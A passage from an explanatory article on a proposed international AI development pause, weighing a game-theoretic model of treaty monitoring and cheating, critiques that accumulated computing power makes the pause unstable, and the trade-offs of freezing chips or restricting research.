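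These dates do not estimate how long a real treaty would last. Gan calls the calibration illustrative and says no evidence guides the values that countries place on survival and control. The model also treats the leader's loss of first place as decisive. In the main example, the follower overtakes a leader that waits out the full 36 months, but the leader still finishes first after restarting. If only finishing first mattered, the leader would have no reason to fear that kind of cheating.

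The model's standard for success is also low. The least monitoring that deters cheating catches only about 32% of breaches in time, because the chance of a race is enough to deter a country that already gains from the pause. A government worried about catastrophe would want more certainty, but to catch 90% of breaches at the start of the pause, each country would need to spend about 5.2, more than three times what the pause is worth to it.

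Higher stakes do not always make agreement easier, either. Gan also tries the underlying scenario's much higher risks, which give a race between the two countries an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. A government that discovered cheating would then do better to keep waiting than to join the race, so its threat to respond would not be credible. After 6.1 months of safety research, racing becomes safe enough to make the threat credible, and the agreement can hold until month 10.4. In this version agreement does become easier for a time, but because of safety research during the pause rather than visible harm.

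### Whether to let the chips accumulate

Plan A's main pause would last five years, from 2035 to 2040, far longer than the agreement holds in any version of Gan's main example. Plan A aims for AI to improve mainly through more computing power, partly because better methods would spread more easily to secret projects. It also aims for other countries to catch up with the leaders, to prevent a few companies or governments from monopolising AI. In Gan's model, both choices would shorten the response window.

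*Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, from the research organisation Forethought, explains what could happen if such an agreement broke down. In the scenario, total computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase would make runaway AI progress about five times as fast. Runaway progress that would have taken a year could therefore take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Forethought supports the basic idea of slowing down but thinks that so much unused computing power could make the pause unstable.

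Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that if the deal collapsed, countries should destroy the data centres they had built since signing it. Under Plan A, each country would place its data centres where its rival could disable them. Forethought doubts that inspectors could detect a breach within days, or that a government would destroy much of its own economy's computing power in response. Destroying a rival's data centres would invite the rival to do the same, and the side that cheated might already have copied its new model elsewhere.

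The alternative is to stop building chips and data centres while letting methods improve slowly. In Gan's equation, the response window shrinks because the follower's research capacity grows, so freezing computing power would remove the cause. Forethought leans towards starting this way, because governments could add chips later much more easily than they could destroy them. But better methods are more likely than hardware to reach secret projects, and they would let more groups train a given model. Models that improve through new methods might also be harder to understand than larger models of a familiar kind.

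Freezing the stock of chips would not be enough to restrain frontier training if someone found a method that needed very few of them. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement called for penalties on researchers who share important advances. Another participant objected that such limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe. Plan A would slow the development of new methods but make research public, so that governments and outside scientists could see what the companies were doing. Secrecy might keep a dangerous method from spreading, but it would also make it harder to check whether companies were following an agreement.
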